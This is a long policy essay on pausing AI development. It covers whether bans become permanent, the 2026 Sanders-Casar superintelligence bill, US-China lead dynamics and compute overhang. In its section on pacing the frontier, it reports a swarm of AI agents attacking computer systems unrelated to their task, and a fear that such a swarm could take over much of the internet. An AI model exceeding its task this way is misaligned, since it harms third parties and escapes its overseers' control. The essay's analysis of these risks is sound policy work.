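The two research halts that ended were meant to give scientists and officials time to agree on precautions or a review procedure. Once they had agreed, there was little reason to keep waiting. The lasting bans had public opposition to the technology behind them, or left people with an acceptable substitute.

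AI has some features of each group. Investors, companies and armed forces would press to end a ban much harder than anyone presses to allow human cloning. But no existing body knows how to certify a superintelligent system as safe, so a halt that depended on that certification would have no obvious end. A ban on only the most capable systems would also leave people with useful medical and scientific AI, which might satisfy enough of them to keep the ban in place.

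Barnett chose these cases to illustrate a possibility, so the share that lasted is weak evidence of how likely an AI pause is to become permanent. None of them involved governments everywhere giving up a technology that promised enormous wealth and power. Germany, for example, closed its reactors while China built dozens.

### Why governments might keep saying "not today"

A pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but balks at the edge. People often give far more weight to immediate costs than to distant ones. When the launch date for superintelligence arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still to come, so the people in charge postpone it, then do the same when the new date arrives.

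A pause could also become permanent even if nobody is inconsistent. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, so they prefer to wait several decades. By the time those decades pass, a new cohort has replaced them and has its own reasons to wait.

Bostrom's basic timing model suggests that a pause need not be extended forever. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, people with 60 years left to live should launch when the risk has fallen to 13%. Successors who also have 60 years left should accept the same 13%, so a change of generation doesn't by itself push back the launch date. For the delay to go on forever, each cohort would have to either find that research had fallen short and still expect it to go well from then on, or be more cautious than the last. Both are possible, since safety research has no agreed measure of success and richer, longer-lived people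 have more to lose.

Competition usually ends this kind of procrastination, so Bostrom worries least about a pause by the leading developer, more about a moratorium imposed by one government, and most about a worldwide prohibition.

Bostrom thinks a moratorium designed by officials to solve a specific problem is less likely to become permanent than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI, because the movement may make the idea of superintelligence shameful. He sees some promise in narrower agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. Permitting systems that meet a safety standard might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that lawmakers could define the standard precisely enough.

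### Why a long ban might fail

Barnett's case against a long pause is also a reason to doubt that one would last. He estimates that training a human-level AI could eventually take as few as 10^24 operations, based on how much computing the human brain is estimated to do. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023, and the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a worldwide ban raised hardware prices to eleven times their old level, ordinary progress would bring them back down in seven to ten years.

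Better algorithms could undo the ban sooner. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, an elevenfold reduction takes about two and a half years. One reader objected that a ban this severe would destroy the profits that pay for better hardware. Algorithmic research also needs chips for experiments, so it would slow too. The ban would therefore last longer than these estimates imply, but it would still weaken as long as research continued somewhere.

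To stop that research, governments would have to monitor scientists and suppress the exchange of ideas. Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He offers this mainly as a reason not to seek a long pause, but it also means that the window would probably reopen if governments were unwilling or unable to build such a state. If they did build one, people might over the centuries come to see a world without new technology as natural, and the closure could be permanent. Barnett considers that outcome possible but not particularly plausible.

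Barnett's readers disagreed about how much a pause would increase the risk of totalitarianism. One thought people and governments were extremely unlikely to accept a police state rather than end the pause. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century. Another reader expected a successful ban to rely on strong norms and control of the specialised hardware that AI needs, rather than surveillance of everyone.

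Hardware controls are the more realistic way to enforce a ban for a while, because so few factories make advanced chips. They would become less effective as algorithms improved and ordinary computers became powerful enough to develop transformative AI. A worldwide ban is therefore easier to imagine lasting a few decades than lasting centuries.

Governments would also be tempted to defect. Barnett compares a country that kept developing AI to a tax haven, which profits because other countries keep their taxes high. Countries have failed to eliminate tax havens, and he thinks the reward for defecting on AI would be much larger. If one country defected successfully, the ban would fail for everyone.

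One reader took this further and argued that the chance of a worldwide pause was practically zero. He listed ten countries or blocs that could compete to build AI and gave each a 20% chance of agreeing to stop. If they decided independently, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Another reader pointed out that they wouldn't decide independently, since they would all see the same evidence about whether AI was controllable. If their decisions matched perfectly, the chance would be 20%. The real figure lies between the two, and a frightening accident would move it towards 20%.

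Some of the people best placed to break a pause say they would rather keep to one. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes two company heads from early 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Such statements are easy to make while the condition remains unmet, but they suggest that a worldwide pause could begin with some industry support. The same companies would also have strong reasons to lobby for its end.

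Even prominent supporters of a ban don't appear to want it to last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have called for a worldwide treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that they nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. But they may not be the ones who decide how long a ban lasts. One of Barnett's readers warned that people who want a pause to protect jobs could become a far more influential lobby.

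### The bills of 2026

By 2026 politicians had begun to propose permanent bans. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills against superintelligence in the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, became the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill on 23 September.

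*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The ban would cover systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

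Other terms would go further than the headline ban. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before introducing the bill, proposed up to 20 years in prison for people who violated the law and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

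This bill contains all three of Barnett's routes. It explicitly bans superintelligence, with no end date. The pause is temporary, but it ends when a condition is met, not on a set date, and a hostile Congress or president could prolong it by leaving posts in the new department unfilled. The precursor rule could be impossible to meet, because present models can already deceive people in some circumstances. If officials read the rule strictly, it would prohibit much more than superintelligence.

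The ban would also cover most transformative AI. A system that outperformed people in most tasks would very likely be transformative, so an AI that stayed legal would have to be narrow or fairly weak. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. If narrower systems produced those breakthroughs, voters would have less reason to reconsider the ban.

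The computing limit of 10^25 operations may not work for long. At the 2023 price that Barnett gives, that much computing costs about $10 million, so the pause would cover many systems well below the frontier. But he estimates that a human-level system would eventually take 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every nine months, a system that took 10^27 operations today would take less than 10^25 in five years. The law would then depend on testing what systems can do, and regulators can't easily test a system they don't know about.

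An American law could close the window for American companies, but other countries could continue. Sanders and Casar want the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Without such agreements, Bostrom's point about competition applies, and the United States would face pressure to repeal the law as rivals advanced. Even with agreements, a later Congress could change the law.

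The bill is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The same week Sanders unveiled it, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, called for a more measured approach. Still, several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. One engineer at Google DeepMind said a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future", a shorter period than a permanent ban would cover.

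Other measures restrict the construction of data centres. The U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March 2026, would stop new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It too has no fixed end date, but it would only slow the growth of compute, and developers could still build abroad. A local vote against a data centre has even less effect, because the developer can look for another site.

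### How much the danger should change the date

Applying the earlier launch rule to Barnett's range requires two more assumptions. The first is when a long halt might begin, since he gives no time frame. If the chance that one begins within 20 years is 10% or 50%, the closure hazard is about 0.5% or 3.5% a year. The second is the share of these halts that would never end, on which nobody has good evidence. The table uses the same starting risk of 30%, falling by about 10% a year, and a background risk of 0.1% a year. It assumes that a halt that does end causes no loss.

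| Share of long halts that never end | Best wait if a long halt has a 10% chance | Best wait if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 years | 34 years |
| One in ten | 30 years | 19 years |
| Half | 21 years | 7 years |
| All | 16 years | 1 year |

Someone who reads Barnett's upper figure as a 50% chance that a long halt becomes permanent would launch after about a year, while someone who puts that chance at 10% should wait almost two decades. A worldwide ban would be hard to sustain, so the 10% row is more believable than the bottom row, and even 10% may be too high.

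On the impersonal view, a temporary halt loses almost nothing, because humanity would want to wait anyway in this example. If researchers used the time for safety work, a 20-year ban would count towards the delay that is optimal under the model. The loss is much greater on the person-affecting view, because at the present death rate about one in seven people now alive would die during the ban, whether or not governments lifted it afterwards.

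### How haste could bring about a ban

In the table, the chance of a ban depends only on how many years pass. But people call for bans in response to what AI does. Barnett observed that before 2022 hardly anyone concerned about AI risk demanded strict and immediate regulation, and that such demands became common as AI improved. He expected stronger AI to bring stronger demands.

If each new level of ability alarms the public by about the same amount, hurrying doesn't avoid the danger of a ban, because the world still passes through the same alarming stages. Speed helps only by giving lawmakers less time to respond to each stage, but it also gives developers less time to reassure them. A slower pace might make each stage less frightening, though it would also give opponents longer to organise.

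Accidents could make haste counterproductive, as in the earlier comparison of a hurried three-year programme with a careful eight-year one. Suppose now that the hurried programme has a 10% chance each year of an accident serious enough to alarm the world, and the careful one a 2% chance. Let f be the chance that such an accident leads to a permanent worldwide ban, and b the yearly chance of such a ban without an accident. The chance of losing the window is then roughly

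3b + 0.30f for the hurried programme, and 8b + 0.16f for the careful one.

The hurried programme is less likely to lose the window only if b is greater than 0.028f. If one accident in five leads to a permanent ban, b has to be above about 0.56% a year. If one in a hundred does, b has to be above only 0.028% a year. People who want to hurry to avoid a ban therefore have to believe that politicians might ban AI permanently without much provocation, but would be unlikely to do so after a disaster.

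The history of nuclear power suggests that f is low but not zero. The Fukushima accident led Germany to close its reactors, but many countries kept theirs, and Japan began restarting some of its own in 2015. An AI accident might provoke a wider reaction if people thought the next one could kill everyone, since a reactor accident does limited harm.

Sanders and Casar already cite the industry's conduct to argue for a ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says frightening stories about big technology companies appear "nearly every day". Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems, and he warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl. After an accident, the bill's supporters would have a text ready, though this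 doesn't show that Congress would pass it.

The German case also shows that a ban can fall on companies that did not cause the accident. German power companies lost their reactors because of a disaster at a Japanese plant. One reckless AI developer could similarly bring a ban on all the others, however careful they had been. A developer that hurries therefore gets most of the benefit of finishing first, while its rivals share the political risk. Developers who fear a ban have a reason to support enforceable industry-wide safety standards, which would lower the chance of an accident without requiring anyone to hurry.

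## Whether one country's lead is a closing window

A developer that slows down may also lose its lead, and most public talk of a closing window is about a country losing its lead in this way. The window closes only for that country, since humanity would still get transformative AI if China built it before the United States.

The case for hurrying therefore depends on three more premises: coming first brings a decisive advantage, a country that falls behind cannot catch up, and the rival's success would be far worse than one's own. If any of them is false, coming second is a loss but not a catastrophe.

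### The case for an American lead

The Washington Examiner's *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* warns that "falling behind may mean never catching up." The usual argument is that AI now speeds up AI research, so the country with better models would also improve them faster. The think tank CNAS (2025) describes a similar cycle for chips, in which the country with the most compute can train better models, put more of them to work and run more of the experiments that lead to the next advance.

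Anthropic's *2028* (2026) expects transformative AI by 2028 and argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now, though the opportunity may not last. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. These governments could also put a model's new military abilities into use within weeks. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and chains them into attacks by itself.

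In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) see a "narrow window" for democracies to pull ahead. Power grids, permits and local politics are making data centres harder to build in the United States, while China already generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity. The United States is the second-best place to build a data centre among the ten countries in their financial model, which excludes China. It would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer. The paper also predicts more accidents if an authoritarian country leads, because officials in such countries suppress bad news, as Soviet officials did before Chernobyl.

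Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips, action against Chinese companies that copy American models, and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want quicker permits and grid connections, though they say their aim is to shift relative progress, which doesn't require the whole build-out to accelerate. Neither paper calls on developers to build more powerful models sooner. *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (Brookings, 2026) argues for attracting foreign talent. A lead depends on the speed of both countries, so a government that thinks the window is real can also protect its lead without hurrying, by slowing the rival or guarding its own secrets.

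### Whether coming first is decisive

Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage has many critics. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which abilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he adds, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it.

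Other critics, such as McDonald and Burrows in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model. Sebastian Mallaby says much the same on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026). Anthropic partly agrees, warning that the word "race" suggests a finish line that does not exist, and that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

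These objections are strong when the lead is a few months in today's models. They are weaker if AI could do decades of weapons research in a year, because a lead of a few months might then be enough to disarm a rival. Nobody has shown how capable AI would have to be for that, or how long the lead would have to last.

### How large the lead is

The best American models are months ahead of China's. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a policy analyst saying that observers used to put China about seven months behind. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* cites a finding that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart, but a gap in test scores is hard to convert into months.

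The lead in compute is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of more than six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, October 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, used nine to one. The sources count different things, so these figures do not show a trend.

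China could not have reached a ninth of the American compute total with only its own chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the AI chips China made in 2025 had only 1% to 4% of the computing power of those the United States made, and that the figure will be 1% to 2% in 2026. Much of China's compute must therefore come from foreign-made chips, which makes the ratio between the two countries' totals sensitive to export controls.

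The American lead in compute is hard to reconcile with the American lead in capability. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, the American lead in capability should grow by almost 11 months every year, but it has stayed at several months.

Copying probably explains much of the difference. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic says distillation and loopholes in the export controls have kept them close. Parrack adds that a foreign state could steal a model and immediately eliminate much of the lead. But a country cannot overtake another just by copying it, and if the leader slows down, there is less to copy. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow China too, though nobody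 has measured by how much.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the fear of a Chinese lead but wants to slow down. He gave two reasons in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over much of the internet.

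The essay proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he believes coordination would let American companies take that time without losing their country's lead.

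In November, Amodei still rejected a full stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit AI that builds its own successors, and slow the pace at the frontier. Anthropic also took some voluntary steps, including a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the stage in which a new model first learns from large amounts of data.

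That delay will have little effect on when transformative AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland predicts that if it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which would delay such AI by about 3.5 to 5 months.

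As a hypothetical example, suppose the American lead is equally likely to be any length between 2 and 12 months, and China does not change its pace. The United States would keep first place after a delay of four weeks or less. It would have a 15% chance of losing first place after a delay of 3.5 months, and a 30% chance after 5 months. It would certainly lose first place after Amodei's extra year or two unless China slowed as well.

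Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how bad a Chinese success would be. Suppose the transition carries a 20% risk of catastrophe without the delay, and the risk is the same whichever country goes first. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk below the level in the table.

| Value of a Chinese success compared with an American one | If the delay has a 15% chance of losing first place | If it has a 30% chance |
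|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Half | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| Nothing | 5.9% | No reduction is enough |

Someone who expects a Chinese success to be nearly as good as an American one should accept the delay for a modest gain in safety, while someone who considers a Chinese success worthless should refuse the longer delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. People often present a disagreement about how good a Chinese success would be as one about how dangerous AI is.

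The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Automated repression is a serious danger, and Anthropic cites surveillance in Xinjiang as a warning. It also reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When tested with a common method of bypassing safeguards, it adds, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But those tests measure resistance to misuse and are little evidence of which country would keep control of a superintelligent system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. If people lose control of such a system, it matters little which country built it.

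### Whether the United States can afford it

Parrack argues that the leading country can pace its AI development, because its lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. By pacing, he means running frontier research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. This may not slow research much, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft.

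A lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute can match the rival's research effort with only 29% of its own compute. If China has one unit of compute in total and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one. American companies and armed forces could then run far more AI workers than China's, even if both countries' models were equally good.

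The first of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while competing American companies could not. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, while all the large computing clusters in China made up about 14% of the world total in 2025. Google could therefore match a pooled Chinese project if it devoted enough of its chips to research, though a smaller American developer might fall behind.

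The objection that export controls might fail is more serious, because Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If one country had nine units of capacity and the other had one, and they split the next ten equally, the ratio would fall to 14 to 6, or 2.3 to one, in about seven months. A government that expected the controls to collapse would have some reason to use its advantage early, but enforcing the controls would be safer.

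The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident and China might then pull away. Suppose the United States fell three months behind, but its advantage in chips still let it do research 1.9 times as fast as China at equal capability. It would gain 0.9 months on China every month and catch up in a little over three months. China could keep its lead only if better models made its own research at least 1.9 times as fast, cancelling the American advantage. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic's total acceleration since October 2025 was only about that large, so a lead of a few months would probably not speed up China's research that much today. A lead of that length might be enough once AI does nearly all the research. It is therefore doubtful that losing the lead would be permanent now, but it could become so within a few years.

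### Pausing first and negotiating

The AI Futures Project would go further than Amodei. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a safe transition probably requires a deal with China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The group thinks the United States should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, and that even then it should go as slowly as it can without losing, while working to slow China down.

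The plan uses the lead as time for diplomacy. With a seven-month lead, the United States could negotiate for about seven months before China caught up, or longer if Chinese progress depends on copying. The advantage in chips should last longer. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that SMIC, China's main chip maker, would still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, because the most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built.

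Negotiating is risky because China could talk for months while its developers kept working. American negotiators would need a way to check Chinese data centres and a clear idea of when the talks had failed. If the talks did fail, the United States would lose months of its lead but could probably regain them. Under Amodei's plan, there is no obvious way to get the extra year or two if China will not coordinate.

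### Why both sides speed up

Suppose the United States is on course to build transformative AI in January 2030 and China in August. American developers worry about their seven-month lead, cut back on safety work and move their date to July 2029. Chinese developers now face a gap of 13 months, so they also cut back on safety work and move their date to February 2030. The gap is seven months again, and each side has lost six months of safety work.

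In 2026, people in both the United States and China took the same model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, as evidence that their own time was short. Anthropic presented it as a sign that American policymakers had to act more urgently. It also quoted a Chinese security analyst who felt that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had a Gatling gun. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap as Anthropic said Mythos was getting closer to self-improvement. The two sides may also overestimate each other, as Americans did when they feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union.

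Supporters of an American lead know that a close race is dangerous. Situational Awareness warned in 2024 that two sides in a tight race would abandon caution because each feared the other. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that a clear democratic lead would relieve the pressure to rush. It would do so for American developers if they used the lead to work on safety. But an attempt to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months gives Chinese leaders a reason to hurry, because they would face what Americans fear from China, a lead they could not close.

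Careful, well-informed governments can fall into the same trap. Suppose two countries are equally likely to finish first if they go at the same pace, but a country that hurries alone finishes first 90% of the time. The transition has a 30% risk of catastrophe if the winner hurried and 20% if it did not. Each country values its own success at 100, the other's at 50 and a catastrophe at zero. The table shows the average result for each country.

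| | China is careful | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is careful | 60 for each | US 39.5, China 67 |
| The United States hurries | US 67, China 39.5 | 52.5 for each |

The United States does better by hurrying whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both hurry, and each gets an expected payoff of 52.5 instead of the 60 it would get if neither hurried. Neither is more likely to finish first, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 20% to 30%.

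The trap depends on how badly each side wants to avoid the other's success. If each valued the other's success at 80 instead of 50, a country would do best to be careful as long as the other was careful too. Each would then keep an agreement if it could check that the other was doing the same, and embedded evaluators or data centre inspections would help with that. At 50, each side gains by cheating, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

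It also depends on how much hurrying changes who wins. If the slower country can copy or steal the leader's models, a country that hurries while the other is careful might raise its chance of finishing first only from 50% to 60%. With the original values, each country would then do slightly better by being careful, whatever the other did. Better security at American labs would protect their lead, but it would also make hurrying more rewarding, so a government that tightens security has a greater need for an agreement on pace.

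## Whether waiting removes the chance to go slowly or to regulate

An agreement between governments to slow AI down would not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. Some people want to build transformative AI soon, before there are enough chips and methods to cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Others want to regulate soon, while governments can still keep track of the chips. Both arguments hold that waiting would leave humanity able to build transformative AI but would remove a safer way of doing it.

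### How an overhang builds up

Suppose governments ban larger training runs for six years while chip makers carry on as before. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a developer with $10 billion to spend on a training system can buy eight times as much computing power when the ban ends as when it started. The developer can then go straight to a model trained with that much compute. Without the ban, developers would have released several models along the way, and people could have learned from each of them.

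An eightfold jump is only about 20 months of growth at the recent rate of 3.5-fold a year. But better training methods that went unused during the ban would add to the jump. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If the ban slowed that to 1.5-fold a year, better methods would add a factor of 11 over six years, and the whole jump would be about 90-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the combined growth from larger training runs and better training methods at more than tenfold a year. The six-year ban in this example would therefore store up about two years of progress at the pre-ban pace.

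The stock of computing power could grow much larger if companies kept building data centres, as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan allows. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which criticises the plan, argues that methods would accumulate too. Companies would have to publish new algorithms, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones almost immediately. The paper estimates that AI would improve itself about 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033, cutting a year-long process to two weeks, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040, cutting the same process to less than a day.

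### The case for building sooner

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some supporters of haste want takeoff to start early so that it will be slow. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the overhang is plausibly small now, that a moratorium on large training runs would enlarge it, and that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before. The post acknowledges that a slower takeoff has to add more safety than the earlier start takes away.

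In an invented example, the world without a pause has three more years before a takeoff that lasts two years. With a six-year pause, it has nine years before a takeoff that lasts six months. The pause gains six years of preparation and loses a year and a half of takeoff, so it is a bad trade only if a year of takeoff is worth more than four earlier years. Gan tried a threefold gain in research productivity for stronger models, which would make a year of takeoff worth three earlier years and favour the pause. If half of what researchers learned early also went out of date, a year of takeoff would be worth six earlier years, which favours haste. Nobody has measured the productivity gain or how much early research goes out of date.

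The best-known version of the argument comes from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The company wanted a gradual transition so that people and institutions would have time to understand AI and adapt. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued that shorter timelines would make coordination easier and would probably mean a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". But OpenAI also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. Such a limit would reduce the overhang without hurrying AI development.

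OpenAI then set out to increase the supply of chips, and by February 2024 Altman was pursuing a plan reported to cost $7 trillion. He told critics of the plan that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write about why it would fail (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*). In August 2025 he predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

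Critics said Altman's chip plans contradicted his overhang argument. Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, argued that by Altman's 2023 reasoning, more compute would make the transition more dangerous. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the overhang argument an excuse and say the chip plans showed it was hollow.

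The critics are right that buying more chips makes a jump easier. Altman could answer that chips in use are not an overhang, since no idle stock builds up if OpenAI puts every new chip to work at once. But most of those chips serve customers, and a developer whose AI could suddenly do research could switch them to that work. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run uses only about 2.5% of the world's AI capacity, which suggests that a large reserve already exists without any pause. The criticism suggests that OpenAI is inconsistent, but a pause could still create an overhang whatever OpenAI does.

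OpenAI has also changed its view, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, and now expects AGI to come through steady improvements rather than in one dramatic moment. Anyone who shares that view has less reason to hurry to avoid a sudden takeoff.

### Whether other technologies jumped after a halt

Jeffrey Heninger looked for past cases of overhang in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). In an overhang, progress should be steady, then stop because of something outside the technology, then quickly return to the old trend because the technology's main input kept improving during the halt. Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example.

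The land speed record came closest to catching up after a pause. It stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War, and drivers made little progress until 1963, when a car broke it using a jet engine, which engineers had developed for aircraft during the halt. The record then rose very fast for two years, without quite reaching the old trend. Optical cables also improved rapidly after a pause, but the cause of that pause was technical, since the next generation needed three design changes at once. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had become much cheaper to make.

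Heninger also considers nuclear power. Its supporters think lighter regulation could cut the cost of building reactors to about a tenth. They do not expect costs to fall to a millionth, which is roughly where the 1960s trend would have led by now.

According to AI Impacts, jumps may be rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, and because investors and skilled people leave a field once its prospects look poor. Suppliers also have less reason to improve an input after they lose a big customer. Chip makers would lose less business if a ban covered only training, because companies could still buy chips to run existing models. A reader of AI Impacts objected that AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

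Heninger's search makes a jump look less likely but doesn't rule one out. It also reveals a tension between two arguments for haste, that a pause might become permanent and that it might lead to a jump, because a jump can happen only if the pause ends. Someone who gives a pause a 30% chance of becoming permanent can fear a jump in at most the other 70% of cases.

### How to avoid a jump

Governments could include chips in a pause. One participant in the debate about AI Futures Project's scenario would let research continue but heavily restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Fewer chips would also slow progress in methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In that model, halving the growth rate of research compute eventually halves the growth rate of task length. However,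 limits on chips also hold back the useful AI that people already have.

Governments could also restart development in stages. In Gan's model, compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In the six-year example, the stock of compute is eight times as large, so a developer that used to spend half of its compute on research would need only a sixteenth to resume at the old speed. Regulators could then raise that share in steps. This works only if the pause ends in an orderly way, because if it ends when one country cheats, nobody will wait for the next step.

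Even an unplanned catch-up might not be worse than steady progress. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with no progress in safety research during the pause. Compute still grows, so the developer later passes through the most dangerous levels faster and spends less time running dangerous models, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the model in use during the pause is already dangerous.

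The result depends on the model's assumption that the danger of moving to a stronger AI depends on how much stronger it is, not on how quickly developers get there. People who fear an overhang would reject this assumption. If moving twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous per month, catching up could add more risk than it removes. The case for haste depends more on whether this is true than on the size of the overhang.

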